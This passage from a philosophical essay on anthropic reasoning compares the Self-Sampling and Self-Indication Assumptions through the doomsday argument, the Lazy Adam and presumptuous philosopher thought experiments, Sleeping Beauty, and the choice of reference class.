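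Adelstein reports two further replies from Ćirković. One compares Adam with a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. We can be sure in advance that something will stop the traveller, and Adam should likewise expect something to stop his scheme. He may never carry it out, or he and Eve may have a child but few descendants, so he needn't expect the deer. Adelstein answers with a device that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up as 47. The world faces no other serious threats and will have a large future population if it survives. Since the future population has no more likely way to be small, a believer in the doomsday argument has to expect a 47. If survival would make the total number of people who ever live a thousand times larger, the probability of a 47 rises from 2% to about 95%. Adelstein also finds it odd that Adam should predict his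 own behaviour from how many descendants it would lead to.

Ćirković also replies that the objective chance of a deer stays at one in ten thousand, and only Adam's subjective probability changes. Adelstein agrees that SSA leaves the objective chance alone, but says the problem was always the change in credence. We may reasonably believe that something improbable happened in the past if it explains what we now observe. A future event cannot explain what we have already observed, so its consequences should make no difference to how strongly we expect it.

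A defender of SSA can reject that last step. She thinks our early birth is likely if the total number of people is small and unlikely if it is large, even though most of that total lies in the future. The future doesn't have to cause our birth rank for this to hold. It only has to be statistically related to it, as the number of tickets in a drum is related to the number on a ticket drawn from it. Adelstein's principle about the future is very plausible, but it comes close to assuming that SSA is false.

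### The Adam who learns his place

Adelstein has another argument that relies only on ordinary Bayesian updating. This time Adam does not know who he is, what year it is or whether he is the first human or the last. He gives a credence of 1/2 to the first human having no descendants, and 1/2 to the first human having enough descendants to bring the total to ten billion. Since Adam might be anybody, he thinks his chance of being the first human is one in ten billion if the total is ten billion, and 1 if there is nobody else.

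Then a voice from the heavens tells him that he is Adam, the first human. If he updates in the usual way, the odds become ten billion to one that he will have no descendants. Suppose God adds that he will make Adam a wife, and that the couple will have billions of descendants, unless twenty fair coins all land heads. The prior probability that Adam will be the only human is now the chance of twenty heads, about one in a million. Being the first human favours that outcome by ten billion to one. Combining the two, Adam should put the odds at nearly ten thousand to one in favour of twenty heads.

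In the first version of Lazy Adam, one could say that Adam had nothing to update on because he had never been unsure of his place. In this version he was unsure, and the voice gives him new information. Someone who denies SIA might try to avoid the result by saying that Adam should stay at 1/2 after hearing the voice. That is incoherent for the same reason as the naïve answers about the numbered rooms, because hearing that he was born later would have proved the larger total. Adelstein calls this "heads I win, tails we're even".

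Another response is that later people were never in Adam's reference class. Adelstein objects that this ignores Adam's uncertainty about whether he was one of them. Philosophers who hold that a person could not have had different parents might say that Adam could not have been born later. Adelstein replies that this confuses what is possible with what Adam knows. Someone who believes that everything that happens had to happen should still suspect cheating when an opponent gets ten royal flushes in a row.

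A follower of SIA avoids expecting twenty heads because, before the voice speaks, an Adam who does not know his place gives the larger total ten billion times more weight than its ordinary prior would. When the voice tells him his place, this extra weight cancels out, and he gives the coins their normal chances. Bostrom's theory of observer-moments avoids the conclusion differently, by putting the Adam who knows his place in a different reference class from the Adam who does not. This has the same drawback as it did in the case of the numbered rooms.

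Adelstein concludes that only SIA avoids the doomsday argument and its relatives. The argument does not quite establish this, because it shows only that an Adam who updates in the usual way cannot give the two totals their ordinary probabilities both before and after he learns his place. It does not settle in which of these two states his probabilities should match the ordinary ones, or why.

### Deferring to objective chance

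Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, answers this with a claim about chance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should ordinarily have a credence of 1/2 that it will land heads. This is an instance of what Lewis called the Principal Principle, the rule that credences should match the known chances unless one has "inadmissible" evidence, such as a glimpse of the coin after it has landed.

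Bostrom had already seen that the doomsday argument might conflict with the Principal Principle. In his example, an amateur scientist called Quantum Joe is the only observer so far. He builds a device that has a 10% chance of producing a zero, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him if the device produces any other digit. Joe accepts the 10% figure, but under SSA, being the first observer raises his credence in a zero to about 99.9%. Bostrom says that Joe's birth rank is inadmissible evidence, so the Principal Principle doesn't apply to him. Physical chances summarise facts about the world but leave out facts about who one is, and Bostrom thinks it should be no surprise if facts about who one is sometimes override those chances.

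Thomas proposes instead that chances fix our credences once our evidence is fully self-locating, meaning that it picks out at most one person and one time in each possible world. He reasons that people who guide their expectations by known chances almost always know who they are and roughly when they live. If that knowledge suspended the rule that credences should follow known chances, the rule would apply only to people with no idea who or where they were, and nobody has ever been in that condition.

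In Thomas's doomsday example, there is a 1/2 chance of early extinction, with 100 billion people in total, and a 1/2 chance of late extinction, with 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Exactly one person has that rank in either case, so your evidence is now fully self-locating, and your credence in early extinction should be 1/2. Learning your rank multiplied the odds of early extinction by a million, so Thomas concludes that they must have been one to a million before you learned it. He admits that this is "ridiculously" confident, but replies that a person with no idea who she is would be in a ridiculous position anyway, and he doesn't think our intuitions about her deserve much weight.

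The same principle gives an answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday, and if a fair coin lands tails, they erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, it could be Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she were told that it is Monday, she would know her place in either world, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So she must already think the two Monday possibilities equally likely. If she were told instead that it is either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails, she would again have one possible place in each world, so these two must also be equally likely. Her credence in each of the three possibilities should therefore be 1/3. Thomas reaches this result without assuming that Beauty should be indifferent between places just because they look alike from the inside.

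He goes on to prove a general formula, which he calls Proportionality. Suppose that you know you are a G and want to know whether you are also an F. Then:

credence that I am an F = expected number of people who are both F and G ÷ expected number of people who are G

The known chances determine the expected numbers, and if time matters, you count each person at each time separately. In the doomsday example, let G be "a person" and F be "a person in a world that ends early". Before you know your rank, the expected number of people in worlds that end early is half of 100 billion, and the expected number of people overall is that plus half of 100 quadrillion. The ratio is about one in a million, as before.

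SIA would give the same credences, with the known chances as the prior, but Thomas does not accept the usual reason for them. Defenders of SIA treat the fact that I exist as evidence. Thomas thinks I may be able to know I exist without any evidence, in which case my existence cannot support one hypothesis over another. His own argument depends only on how chance should guide belief.

Bostrom can reply that, on his view, knowing who you are makes the chances irrelevant only when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. An ordinary coin toss has no such effect, so he too can give it 1/2. He and Thomas therefore disagree about whether outcomes that create people are exceptions to the Principal Principle. Thomas's rule is simpler and matches what nearly everyone thinks about the deer. Bostrom himself calls the results for Adam, Eve and Joe "deeply counterintuitive", and suggests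 that the lesson may be to look for another version of SSA. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his 2002 book, he uses the same examples as a "wrecking ball" against the version in which all observers share one reference class. On a page of the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, which collects papers on the subject, he says that he does not think the doomsday argument is valid.

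Leslie defends the argument but, according to Bostrom, thinks it is much weaker if the world is indeterministic and nothing yet settles how long humanity will last, though other supporters disagree. Olum objects that the risk of extinction would then depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics, so physicists who disagree about the interpretation would have to give different odds for the same disaster. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch, so the small and the large populations both exist, and supporters of the doomsday argument agree that it does not apply.

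Thomas's answer covers only cases where there are chances to defer to. When we compare two scientific theories, there may be no sense in which one of them had a 50% chance of being true. Suppose that humanity's survival depends on a digit of a physical constant that nobody has measured. We might call the possible digits equally likely, but on Thomas's account this could mean two things. They could be equally likely for someone who has no idea who she is, in which case learning her birth rank will favour early extinction, as Carter and Leslie say. Or they could be equally likely for people who already know their place in history and so have nothing left to update on. He thinks our ordinary judgements of plausibility are probably of the second kind, since we make them knowing who we are.

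Thomas also acknowledges a difficulty with duplicates. Suppose the 100 quadrillion people in the late-extinction world form a million distant groups, each an exact copy of the 100 billion people who would exist if extinction came early. Even if you knew everything about yourself and your surroundings, you could be in any of a million places in that world. Your evidence could not become fully self-locating, and under Proportionality you would favour late extinction by a million to one, although its chance is only 1/2. Thomas accepts this result. Adelstein, defending SIA, accepts a similar result about the past. Suppose a finite universe would have become infinite a century ago only if a poker game had produced a long run of royal flushes. A follower of SIA should then believe that the game did produce them. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, because in both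 cases something we observe now would have been much less likely if the event had not happened.

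## The case for self-indication and the presumptuous philosopher

SIA gets rid of the doomsday argument, but that does not make SIA true. Ćirković calls it ad hoc and finds no compelling evidence for it apart from this benefit. Its defenders think it follows from a simple application of Bayes' rule. I might not have existed, and a larger population would have made my existence more likely, so my existence is evidence for a larger population.

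### More chances to exist

The oldest form of the idea is that a larger population gives me more chances to exist. *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* describes these as more "slots for you to be born into" and credits Dieks with a more detailed version. Suppose humanity will fill either a hundred places or a million, in order of birth, and I have the same tiny chance of being born into any one of them. I am then ten thousand times as likely to exist if there are a million places. My chance of being the fourteenth person is the same in both cases, which seems right, since it is hard to see how later births could affect it.

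The same picture gives SSA's answer only if I am equally likely to exist however many people there are. My chance of being the fourteenth person would then be ten thousand times lower if a million people will live than if a hundred will, as if each later birth reduced my chance of an early one. The same work discusses a stronger claim, that my position in history cannot be random unless my chance of being born depends on how many people there are. If that is right, anyone who treats her birth rank as random is already committed to SIA.

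A defender of SSA doesn't have to accept this. When she calls her birth rank random, she means only that she had no reason to expect one rank over another, which doesn't imply anything about how likely she was to exist.

Stuart Armstrong, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that SIA is mostly just Bayesian updating if the universe contains no exact duplicates of me. An outside observer who learned that I exist would favour theories that made my existence likely, and Armstrong thinks I should make the same update.

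What the outsider should conclude, however, depends on how she learns that I exist. Suppose she has a list of possible people, picks my entry and checks whether I exist. If I do, she has evidence for a large population, because in a small one most of the people listed would not exist. Now suppose she asks to meet any inhabitant of the universe, and I turn up. Somebody would have turned up whatever the population, so meeting me gives her no evidence about its size. Likewise, the catch in Eddington's net was informative only if the net could have brought up something else. SIA treats my discovery that I exist like a successful check of the list, and SSA treats it like meeting whoever turned up.

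### Possible people and actual people

Olum defends SIA by arguing that we should treat possible people the same way as actual ones. In his example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Leslie, Bostrom and Olum would all agree that if God had created both groups, I should be about 99% confident of being in the larger one before looking at the number on my door. They would also agree that if I then found that my room was one of the first ten, I should think I was equally likely to be in either group. Olum holds that I should reason the same way when only one of the groups will exist.

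To support this, he describes an experiment on people who already exist, similar to ones Paul Bartha and Chris Hitchcock had discussed. A large pool of subjects sit in separate waiting rooms. In the random version, the experimenter tosses a coin, picks ten subjects at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. In the guaranteed version, she picks me however the coin lands, together with nine others on heads or 999 on tails, and shuffles us among the rooms. He expects everyone to agree on the right credences in both versions.

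| | Random version | Guaranteed version |
|---|---|---|
| My credence in tails once I am in a numbered room | 99% | 50% |
| My credence in tails once I know my room is one of the first ten | 50% | 1% |

SIA gives the credences in the first column, and SSA those in the second. Olum thinks that creation resembles the random version, because everyone God creates can reason in the same way. In the guaranteed version, at most ten people could have had a guarantee like mine, so if the coin lands tails, at least 990 others are there by luck. To apply that version to my own existence, I would have to believe that God was bound to create me however the coin fell, but was not bound to create most of the others. Pointing out that I do exist doesn't help, since the subjects in the random version can also see that the experimenter picked them.

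The argument works against anyone who thinks she had to exist, but SSA does not require this. Its defender can say that somebody was going to exist on either outcome, and that she is one of whoever does. She can also object to the pool itself. The subjects the experimenter passes over are real people, and she could have been any of them, but if God creates ten people instead of a thousand, the other 990 do not exist.

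Olum also argues that credences jump abruptly under SSA. Suppose that tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number N. If N is 0, I can be certain of tails, because I would not exist if the coin had landed heads. Under SIA, my credence in heads is N/(N + 10 billion), which falls smoothly to 0 as N does. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 down to N = 1, then drops to 0 when N is 0.

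The jump looks less arbitrary if we vary the chance that heads produces anybody. Suppose on heads God creates one person with probability q and otherwise nobody. Under SSA, my credence in heads is then q/(1 + q), which also falls smoothly from 1/2 to 0 as q goes from 1 to 0. Under SSA, my credence depends on how likely each hypothesis makes it that anybody exists, but not on how many people exist beyond that. The two sides disagree about whether the number should matter too, so the jump gives a believer in SSA little reason to change her mind.

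*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* extends the case from people to moments with a version of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers wake the sleeper on the first day, and that evening someone deals ten poker hands. Unless all ten are royal flushes, which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁵⁸, the researchers will wake her on infinitely many later days, erasing her memory each time. The argument doesn't depend on infinity, and 10⁷⁰ wakings are enough. If she gives the flushes only a 1 in 10⁵⁸ chance on waking, as people who answer 1/2 in the original puzzle would, then learning that it is the first day must make her almost certain that the evening's hands will all be royal flushes. This is because a waking is 10⁷⁰ times as likely to be on the first day if she wakes only once. If she instead counts wakings as SIA counts people, she starts out far more confident that there will be many,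 and learning the day returns her estimate for the flushes to about 1 in 10⁵⁸.

### Blueberries and eggs

Adelstein compares the evidence of one's own existence with finding a blueberry, which is some reason to think that the world contains more blueberries. One might object that finding a blueberry in my garden suggests that blueberries are common in places like my garden, but not that the universe is large enough to hold a great many. Adelstein agrees, because I searched only a small area. But if I had thought of one possible blueberry at random and could find out whether it existed anywhere at all, learning that it did would be evidence for a large total. On this view, my existence is like the second case, because I would know that I existed wherever I was.

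This answers the worry about a limited search area. But the second case also requires me to choose the blueberry before I know whether it exists, and I did not choose a possible person and then discover that the person was real. If I pick a blueberry off a bush, name it and then observe that this particular blueberry exists, I learn nothing about how many others there are.

Adelstein has another example that supplies the missing choice. Suppose that there are a googolplex of eggs (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). On one hypothesis every egg hatches into a person, and on the other only a few million do. Someone who hatches reasons that her egg was far more likely to hatch on the first hypothesis, and so becomes nearly certain of it. The defence of her reasoning has three steps:

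1. Suppose that each potential person was conscious for a few seconds inside the egg and thought about what hatching would show. If so, the hatcher is clearly right to update when she hatches.
2. It can't matter whether she had those few seconds of thought, so she is also right if she did not have them.
3. If the hatcher is right without them, then anyone who takes her own existence as evidence for a large population is right too.

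A follower of SSA can accept the first step. If everyone in an egg was briefly conscious, both hypotheses have a googolplex of observers, and hatching is much more typical of them on the first. Without the moment of consciousness, an unhatched egg never contains an observer, so everyone in the reference class has hatched on either hypothesis, and SSA leaves the odds even. Its followers must therefore reject the second step and say that a few seconds of thought inside an egg can make the difference between even odds and near certainty. That is awkward, especially if the hatcher has forgotten those seconds and only reads about them later.

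The few seconds may still matter. A passenger who walks away from a plane crash has evidence that the crash was mild, because she was on board either way and might have died. The conscious hatcher is in a similar position, since she already existed and might have stayed in her egg. If nobody was conscious in the eggs, it is less clear that *she* could have failed to hatch.

The third step also removes the eggs, which gave both hypotheses the same fixed list of candidates, including the hatcher's egg. A physical theory has no such list. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* treats this as ordinary probability, in which any particular possible jar is more likely to exist if someone makes a million jars. A comment below the essay objects that SIA assumes existing humans were randomly sampled from a finite set of immaterial souls, for which there is no evidence. Another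 comment proposes that observers investigate the causal process that created them and reason accordingly.

Souls may not be necessary, because the list could consist of descriptions. Suppose every observer in the universe remembers the results of 200 fair coin tosses. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. If the universe contains 10²⁴ observers, the chance that any of them remembers exactly my sequence is about 6 × 10⁻³⁷. With 10³⁶ observers, it is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. The fact that somebody has my memories therefore favours the larger population by a trillion to one.

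This defence has two limits. First, it assumes my evidence is that *somebody* remembers the sequence. Under SSA, my evidence is that *I* remember it, which has the same tiny probability in both universes. Second, the defence fails in very large universes. Once there are many more than 10⁶⁰ observers, somebody is practically certain to have my sequence, and adding more people makes that no more likely. SIA would still favour larger populations, because they contain more people who share my memories. This is why Armstrong's condition about duplicates matters. Where nobody has a duplicate, the argument from ordinary evidence is good if "somebody" correctly describes what I know. Where there are duplicates, SIA also depends on the idea that I was a particular candidate for existence, whose chances improved with every additional person who has my memories.

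### The philosopher and the physicists

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite universe, which contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴) according to T1 and a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) according to T2. Theoretical considerations favour neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will settle the question. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because he can already show that T2 is about a trillion times more likely to be true.

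If f is the fraction of observers who have exactly the philosopher's evidence, SIA gives:

T1: 1/2 × 10²⁴ × f

T2: 1/2 × 10³⁶ × f

The ratio is a trillion to one. The example assumes that f is the same in both universes. If all the extra observers on T2 could tell that they were not on Earth, none of them could be the philosopher, and SIA would leave the odds even.

He is in the same position as the woman who woke in one of the ten plain rooms and gave ten to one odds on tails, but his conclusion is about physics and his odds are far longer. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this result as "something close to a reductio" of SIA. They stress that he relies only on the fact that he exists, not on any discovery about the universe. He does not argue that evolution needs many generations to produce a creature like him, or that astronomers have found a vast cosmos full of planets.

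The cancellation that makes SIA harmless in the doomsday argument does not help the presumptuous philosopher, because he would need to know his place in the order of all observers in the cosmos, and his rank among humans does not tell him this. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, presents a doomsday argument for people who do not know their rank. If it succeeded, SIA would have something to cancel here. The SSA formula does not support Monton's argument in this case, because the fraction of observers with the philosopher's evidence is the same on T1 and T2.

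Olum accepts that the philosopher is right. He imagines that scientists agree on a single theory with many universes, some a trillion times larger than others. Someone living in one of them should be almost certain that hers is large. He sees no reason to think differently when the large and small universes belong to rival theories. Followers of SSA will agree about the single theory, because all the observers in it exist. But when the theories are rivals, one set of observers is only hypothetical, so the comparison persuades only those who already treat possible and actual people equally, as Olum does.

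### A penalty for large universes

Olum himself raises a more extreme case, in which a crank believes that every planet has a googolplex of copies on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks this is rubbish, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in a googolplex. If so, SIA makes the crank's theory very likely.

Ćirković complains that SIA supports "all sorts of lunatic theories" if they involve enough observers. He thinks it obvious that a planetary system is more likely to hold a billion inhabitants than 10⁹⁹. A follower of SIA can handle this example, because she counts only people who might be her, and people living 10⁹⁹ to a planetary system would not see her surroundings. The crank's theory is harder to dismiss, because the people on his copies of Earth would see exactly what we see.

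Olum suggests that a theory's prior might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, so that we can avoid believing the crank. He argues that we already reason this way about money. If a stranger asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow, you will presumably refuse, which suggests that you put the chance of payment below 10%. You will also refuse if he promises ten million dollars, so you must put the chance of that payment below one in ten million. Ćirković replies that he would happily hand over a dollar for a promise of ten million. He thinks a gambling machine is a better comparison because it has no motive to cheat. A person should be readier, he argues, to put a dollar into a machine that offers a million than into one that offers ten.

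With this penalty, T2's prior is a trillionth of T1's. SIA then multiplies the odds in T2's favor by a trillion, so the theories end up equally likely, as the physicists thought. Bostrom and Ćirković remark that SIA was supposed to protect us from the doomsday argument, but now we need a special prior to protect us from SIA. They add that Occam's razor is a reason to avoid unnecessary assumptions, not large amounts of matter, and that cosmologists, many of whom think our universe is infinite, show no preference for small ones. More importantly, theoretical considerations make the two priors equal in the story. Even if large universes do deserve a penalty in real life, we can still ask what SIA would recommend if they didn't.

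A second story avoids the penalty on size. By 2200 the physicists have replaced T1 and T2 with T3 and T4, which give the universe the same size. On T4, observers are a trillion times more densely spread than on T3, but still so sparse that we should not expect to see another civilisation on either theory. A penalty on size now affects both theories equally, and SIA again favours T4 by a trillion to one. One could instead penalise the number of observers, by making the prior for a population of N proportional to 1/N. SIA's factor of N would cancel that prior, but nothing would then cancel the other 1/N, which comes from learning one's birth rank, so the doomsday argument would return.

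### Presumption on the other side

If extreme confidence about physics is a reason to reject SIA, it may be a reason to reject SSA as well. *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) changes Bostrom's story so that humanity knows it is alone in the universe and has removed every risk of dying out early. On T1 the universe will last long enough for 10²⁴ people, and on T2 long enough for 10³⁶. This time a follower of SSA interrupts the physicists to say that T1 is about a trillion times more likely, because on T2 we would be living absurdly early. If the two philosophers changed places, neither would adjust the physicists' odds. The essay concludes that the stories, taken together, favour neither rule, and suggests that no third rule will avoid such results entirely.

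Adelstein credits Joe Carlsmith with the general point that SSA is similarly presumptuous, and gives an example about the past. In it, archaeologists find strong evidence that there were once quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us. A philosopher declares that the data must be wrong, because if so many people had already lived, we would be very unlikely to be alive so late.

Suppose there were one quadrillion of these people in addition to the 117 billion we know of, and ignore anyone born in the future. Only about one human in 8,500 would then fall outside the prehistoric group, so SSA shifts the odds against the archaeologists by about 8,500 to 1. SIA leaves the odds unchanged, because the number of people who might be me is the same whether or not the archaeologists are right.

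Good evidence from bones and tools might well outweigh odds of 8,500 to 1, so with these figures the philosopher in the lecture hall is less presumptuous than the one in the physics laboratory. But we can make the prehistoric population as large as we like. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian* uses quintillions of Neanderthals, and even one quintillion would raise the factor to about 8.5 million. A follower of SSA could put prehistoric people in a different reference class, but she would need a reason other than disliking the result. Adelstein argues that the problem affects every view that updates on one's existence and rejects SIA. If someone did not know when she lived and gave no extra weight to large populations, then on learning that she was not prehistoric, she would have to count this as strong evidence against such a large prehistoric population.

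But some shifts of this kind look like good science. Leslie's example, which Olum discusses, is a theory by the astronomer Marochnik that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms turn. Suppose Marochnik had proposed this before anyone knew the Sun's position, and astronomers then found the Sun at almost exactly that distance. Leslie thinks this would be important support for the theory.

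Suppose one star in a thousand lies in the region where Marochnik's theory allows planets, and the rival theory puts planets around every star. Under SSA, the discovery that we are in that region favours Marochnik by a thousand to one. Under SIA it favours him just as strongly, but the rival theory's larger number of observers already favoured it by a thousand to one, so the two factors cancel. Olum admits that this is quite counterintuitive. He compares it with a case in which some galaxies have planets everywhere and others have them only in the special region. Someone who finds herself in that region has no reason to think she is in one kind of galaxy rather than the other, since both have the same number of planets there.

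Ćirković objects that the only reason to consider Marochnik's theory so unlikely in advance is SIA itself. This seems fair. An astronomer who thought both theories equally plausible before the discovery, and gave Marochnik full credit for his prediction, would end up agreeing with SSA. So following either rule sometimes means overruling scientists, and we can't choose between them by charging one with presumption. Adelstein prefers SIA's kind of presumption because it never extends to poker hands that haven't been dealt yet.

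### Doubting the rule itself

Bostrom and Ćirković end the story of T3 and T4 with a bet. The physicists offer the philosopher $1,000 if the experiment favours T4, and he must pay them $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts and loses. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, so the physicists propose to repeat it on the same terms. He accepts again, because the first result only reduced his odds in favour of T4 from a trillion to one to a million to one. Bostrom and Ćirković say that he is "making a fool of himself". A second result favouring T3 would leave him at even odds, and a third would put his odds at a million to one in favour of T3.

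Adelstein replies, again crediting Carlsmith, that only someone completely sure of SIA would behave like this. Nobody should be, given how much philosophers disagree about it. Suppose a woman is 90% confident that SIA is the right rule and 10% confident that SSA is. Under SIA she would give T3 a credence of one in a trillion, and under SSA one half. The experiment then favours T3.

| | Credence before | Probability of a result for T3 | Product | Credence after |
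|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA is right, T3 is true | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 0 |
| SIA is right, T4 is true | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.0018% |
| SSA is right, T3 is true | 0.05 | about 1 | 0.05 | 99.998% |
| SSA is right, T4 is true | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 0.0001% |

Her credence in SIA falls from 90% to about 0.002%, and she is now almost certain of T3. Before the experiment she gave T4 a credence of 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1 instead of a trillion to one. That made the first bet attractive, since it pays on average if the chance of a result for T4 is above 10/11, but she would refuse the second. A result for T4 would have raised her credence in SIA only to about 95%. Very little doubt is needed to protect her in this way, since even an initial doubt about SIA of one in 500,000 would have left her at even odds between the rules after the result for T3.

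The calculation assumes that an experiment can test SIA and SSA, which is not obvious. Neither rule is a claim about how many observers there are, and both are consistent with T3 and with T4. If reason requires us to follow SIA, it presumably does however the experiment turns out. A follower of SIA could then regard the lost bet as bad luck, as the prisoners in the Dungeon's ten red cells could when they guessed blue.

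But we can be uncertain about things that could not have been otherwise, such as whether a long calculation is correct, and we can learn about them from experience. Suppose a woman uses a formula to forecast the weather, and it rains. She has little reason to doubt the formula if it gave a 70% chance of sun, but she should suspect it if it gave odds of a trillion to one in favor of sun. Believing that SIA is the right rule includes believing that we should rely on its odds. It therefore seems reasonable for trust in SIA to depend on how events turn out, just as trust in an expert would.

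Even so, the calculation depends on two choices about how to combine the rules. One is to turn each rule's weights into probabilities that add up to 1 before averaging them. If she averaged the raw weights instead, the enormous numbers of observers in the SIA formula would determine the result almost entirely, despite her 10% doubt. Rescaling first makes sense because only the relative sizes of a rule's weights matter. Multiplying all of SIA's weights by a thousand would not change the probabilities it gives.

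Alternatively, she can start testing the rules only after taking her own existence into account. The 90% must then be her credence in SIA once she knows that she exists. If her existence counted as a test too, it might seem to refute SIA before the physicists had done anything, because on the usual rationale for SIA her existence was extremely unlikely, while on SSA somebody in the reference class was bound to be sampled. Defenders of SIA can reply that the tiny chance ε of a given person being her has no definite value and drops out of the formula, so SIA does not assign her existence a probability that we could compare with SSA's.

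A follower of SIA can also object that the story of the lost bet is unfair to her, because by her own estimate the experiment would favour T3 only about once in a million times. This is true but doesn't answer Bostrom and Ćirković, who object to the odds themselves. The woman with divided credence avoids those odds only because she gives some weight to SSA, and she would be equally safe if she leaned towards SSA instead. In the story of the universe that lasts until the end of time, someone with 90% credence in SSA and 10% in SIA would cut her credence in SSA to about 0.002% if the experiment favoured the longer future. Doubt about the rules therefore protects people who lean towards either one, so it gives no reason to prefer SIA.

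## Choosing a reference class, or doing without one

SIA needs no reference class, because the size of the class cancels out of its formula, but SSA requires one and its answers change with the choice. Cosmologists face the same difficulty when they try to test theories that predict many universes with different physical constants. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) describes the strategy most of them consider promising, which is to assume that such a theory predicts whatever its typical observers would see. But "typical" has no definite meaning until someone decides which observers to include.

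### How the answer depends on who is counted

The machine in the coin example makes one person if a fair coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. So far the reference class has been everyone the machine makes. Suppose now that M other people exist however the coin lands. They know that they are not in any of the rooms, but they belong to the class too, which then has M + 1 members on heads and M + 10 on tails. The SSA formula gives:

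Credence in heads before she sees her room number: (M + 10)/(11M + 20)

Credence in heads after she sees a 1: (M + 10)/(2M + 11)

| Who is in the class | Credence in heads before she knows her room | Credence in heads after she learns it is room 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with her exact evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone in the rooms | 50% | 90.9% |
| The same, plus 10 outsiders | 15.4% | 64.5% |
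| The same, plus 100 outsiders | 9.8% | 52.1% |
| The same, plus 8 billion outsiders | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| SIA, for comparison | 9.1% | 50.0% |

The coin, the rooms and the woman's evidence are the same in every row, but her credence in heads falls from 50% to about 10% if she includes a hundred strangers on another continent in her reference class.

With enough outsiders, SSA gives practically the same answers as SIA. A random member of a very large class is unlikely to be in a room at all, but is about ten times as likely to be in one if ten rooms are occupied instead of one. In the formula, M + 1 and M + 10 are nearly equal when M is large, so dividing by the size of the class barely affects the comparison between heads and tails. Each outcome is then weighted by its prior times the number of people who might be her, as in SIA. Neal points out the same effect in the Sleeping Beauty problem,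 where SSA gives a credence in heads of 1/2 if the class contains only Beauty's own wakings during the experiment, but very close to 1/3 if it contains all human wakings.

The two rules converge only if the number of outsiders is the same on every hypothesis. That is realistic for a coin tossed in a laboratory, which affects a few people in a crowded world. It does not help with the presumptuous philosopher, whose two theories disagree about the number of observers in the whole universe. The doomsday argument can go either way. If the class contains all humans and a fixed number E of other observers, SSA shifts the odds between 200 billion and 200 trillion humans by a factor of

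(200 trillion + E)/(200 billion + E)

With no other observers the factor is 1,000, and with a billion billion aliens it is about 1.0002.

SSA gives the same credences as SIA would if one first divided each world's prior by the number of reference class members it contains. Choosing a reference class therefore amounts to choosing which observers reduce a world's prior in this way.

### Too few and too many

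The narrowest possible class contains only people who have exactly my evidence, so in every world where the class has members, they all have that evidence. My evidence can then rule out worlds where nobody has it, but it can't change the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds. In the table, this produces the pair of 50% answers that no coherent updating can produce.

The narrowest class also prevents people from learning things they obviously can learn. Suppose the machine makes ten people however the coin lands. On heads it paints one door blue and nine red, and on tails it paints nine blue and one red. A woman who finds that her door is blue should think tails nine times as likely as heads. SIA gives this answer, and so does SSA if all ten people are in the class. With the narrowest class, her credence in tails stays at 50%, because somebody finds a blue door on either outcome.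 The same problem arises with the half-life measurement in a very large universe. Bostrom therefore rejects the narrowest class, which he calls R⁰.

A class of all observers lets her learn from the door, but makes it hard for her to believe in other people. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) argues that this class counts against every theory with many distinguishable observers, and so leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only conscious being. Suppose you give solipsism a prior of one in a billion, and the rest of your belief goes to a world of 117 billion humans. If solipsism is true, a random observer is certain to be you, while on the ordinary view the chance is 1 in 117 billion. The odds become about 117 to 1 in favour of your being alone. A much smaller prior for solipsism would avoid this result, but however small you make it, a large enough population of other beings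 would overcome it.

Lacki proposes using facts about one's own position only to weight the places one might occupy, not as direct evidence for or against physical theories. Each place has its own provisional set of credences. The weights take the place of a reference class, and they change as one learns more about where one is.

The class of all observers also needs a boundary. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that one exists, because he thinks "conscious" is a label we put on some physical processes and not a property that a process either has or lacks. He asks whether two mirrors facing each other, or a program that prints one of its own variables, would count as an observer. He thinks that accepting some cases as clear and others as vague, as we do with most words, is too loose for a fundamental theory.

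Neal shows how much can depend on who belongs to the reference class. If sufficiently clever apes belong, then research into whether apes can learn language bears on our chances of colonising the galaxy. Those chances could also depend on whether descendants with computers in their brains would still count as human. Neal also asks why we should count individuals, when many people discuss the doomsday argument together. If we count intellectual communities instead, there were many in the past, there is one today, and a civilisation spread across the galaxy would probably still be one. If civilisation collapsed without killing everyone, there would be many again. SSA then makes us more optimistic, because a future in the galaxy adds fewer members to the class than a collapse does.

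### A matter of judgement

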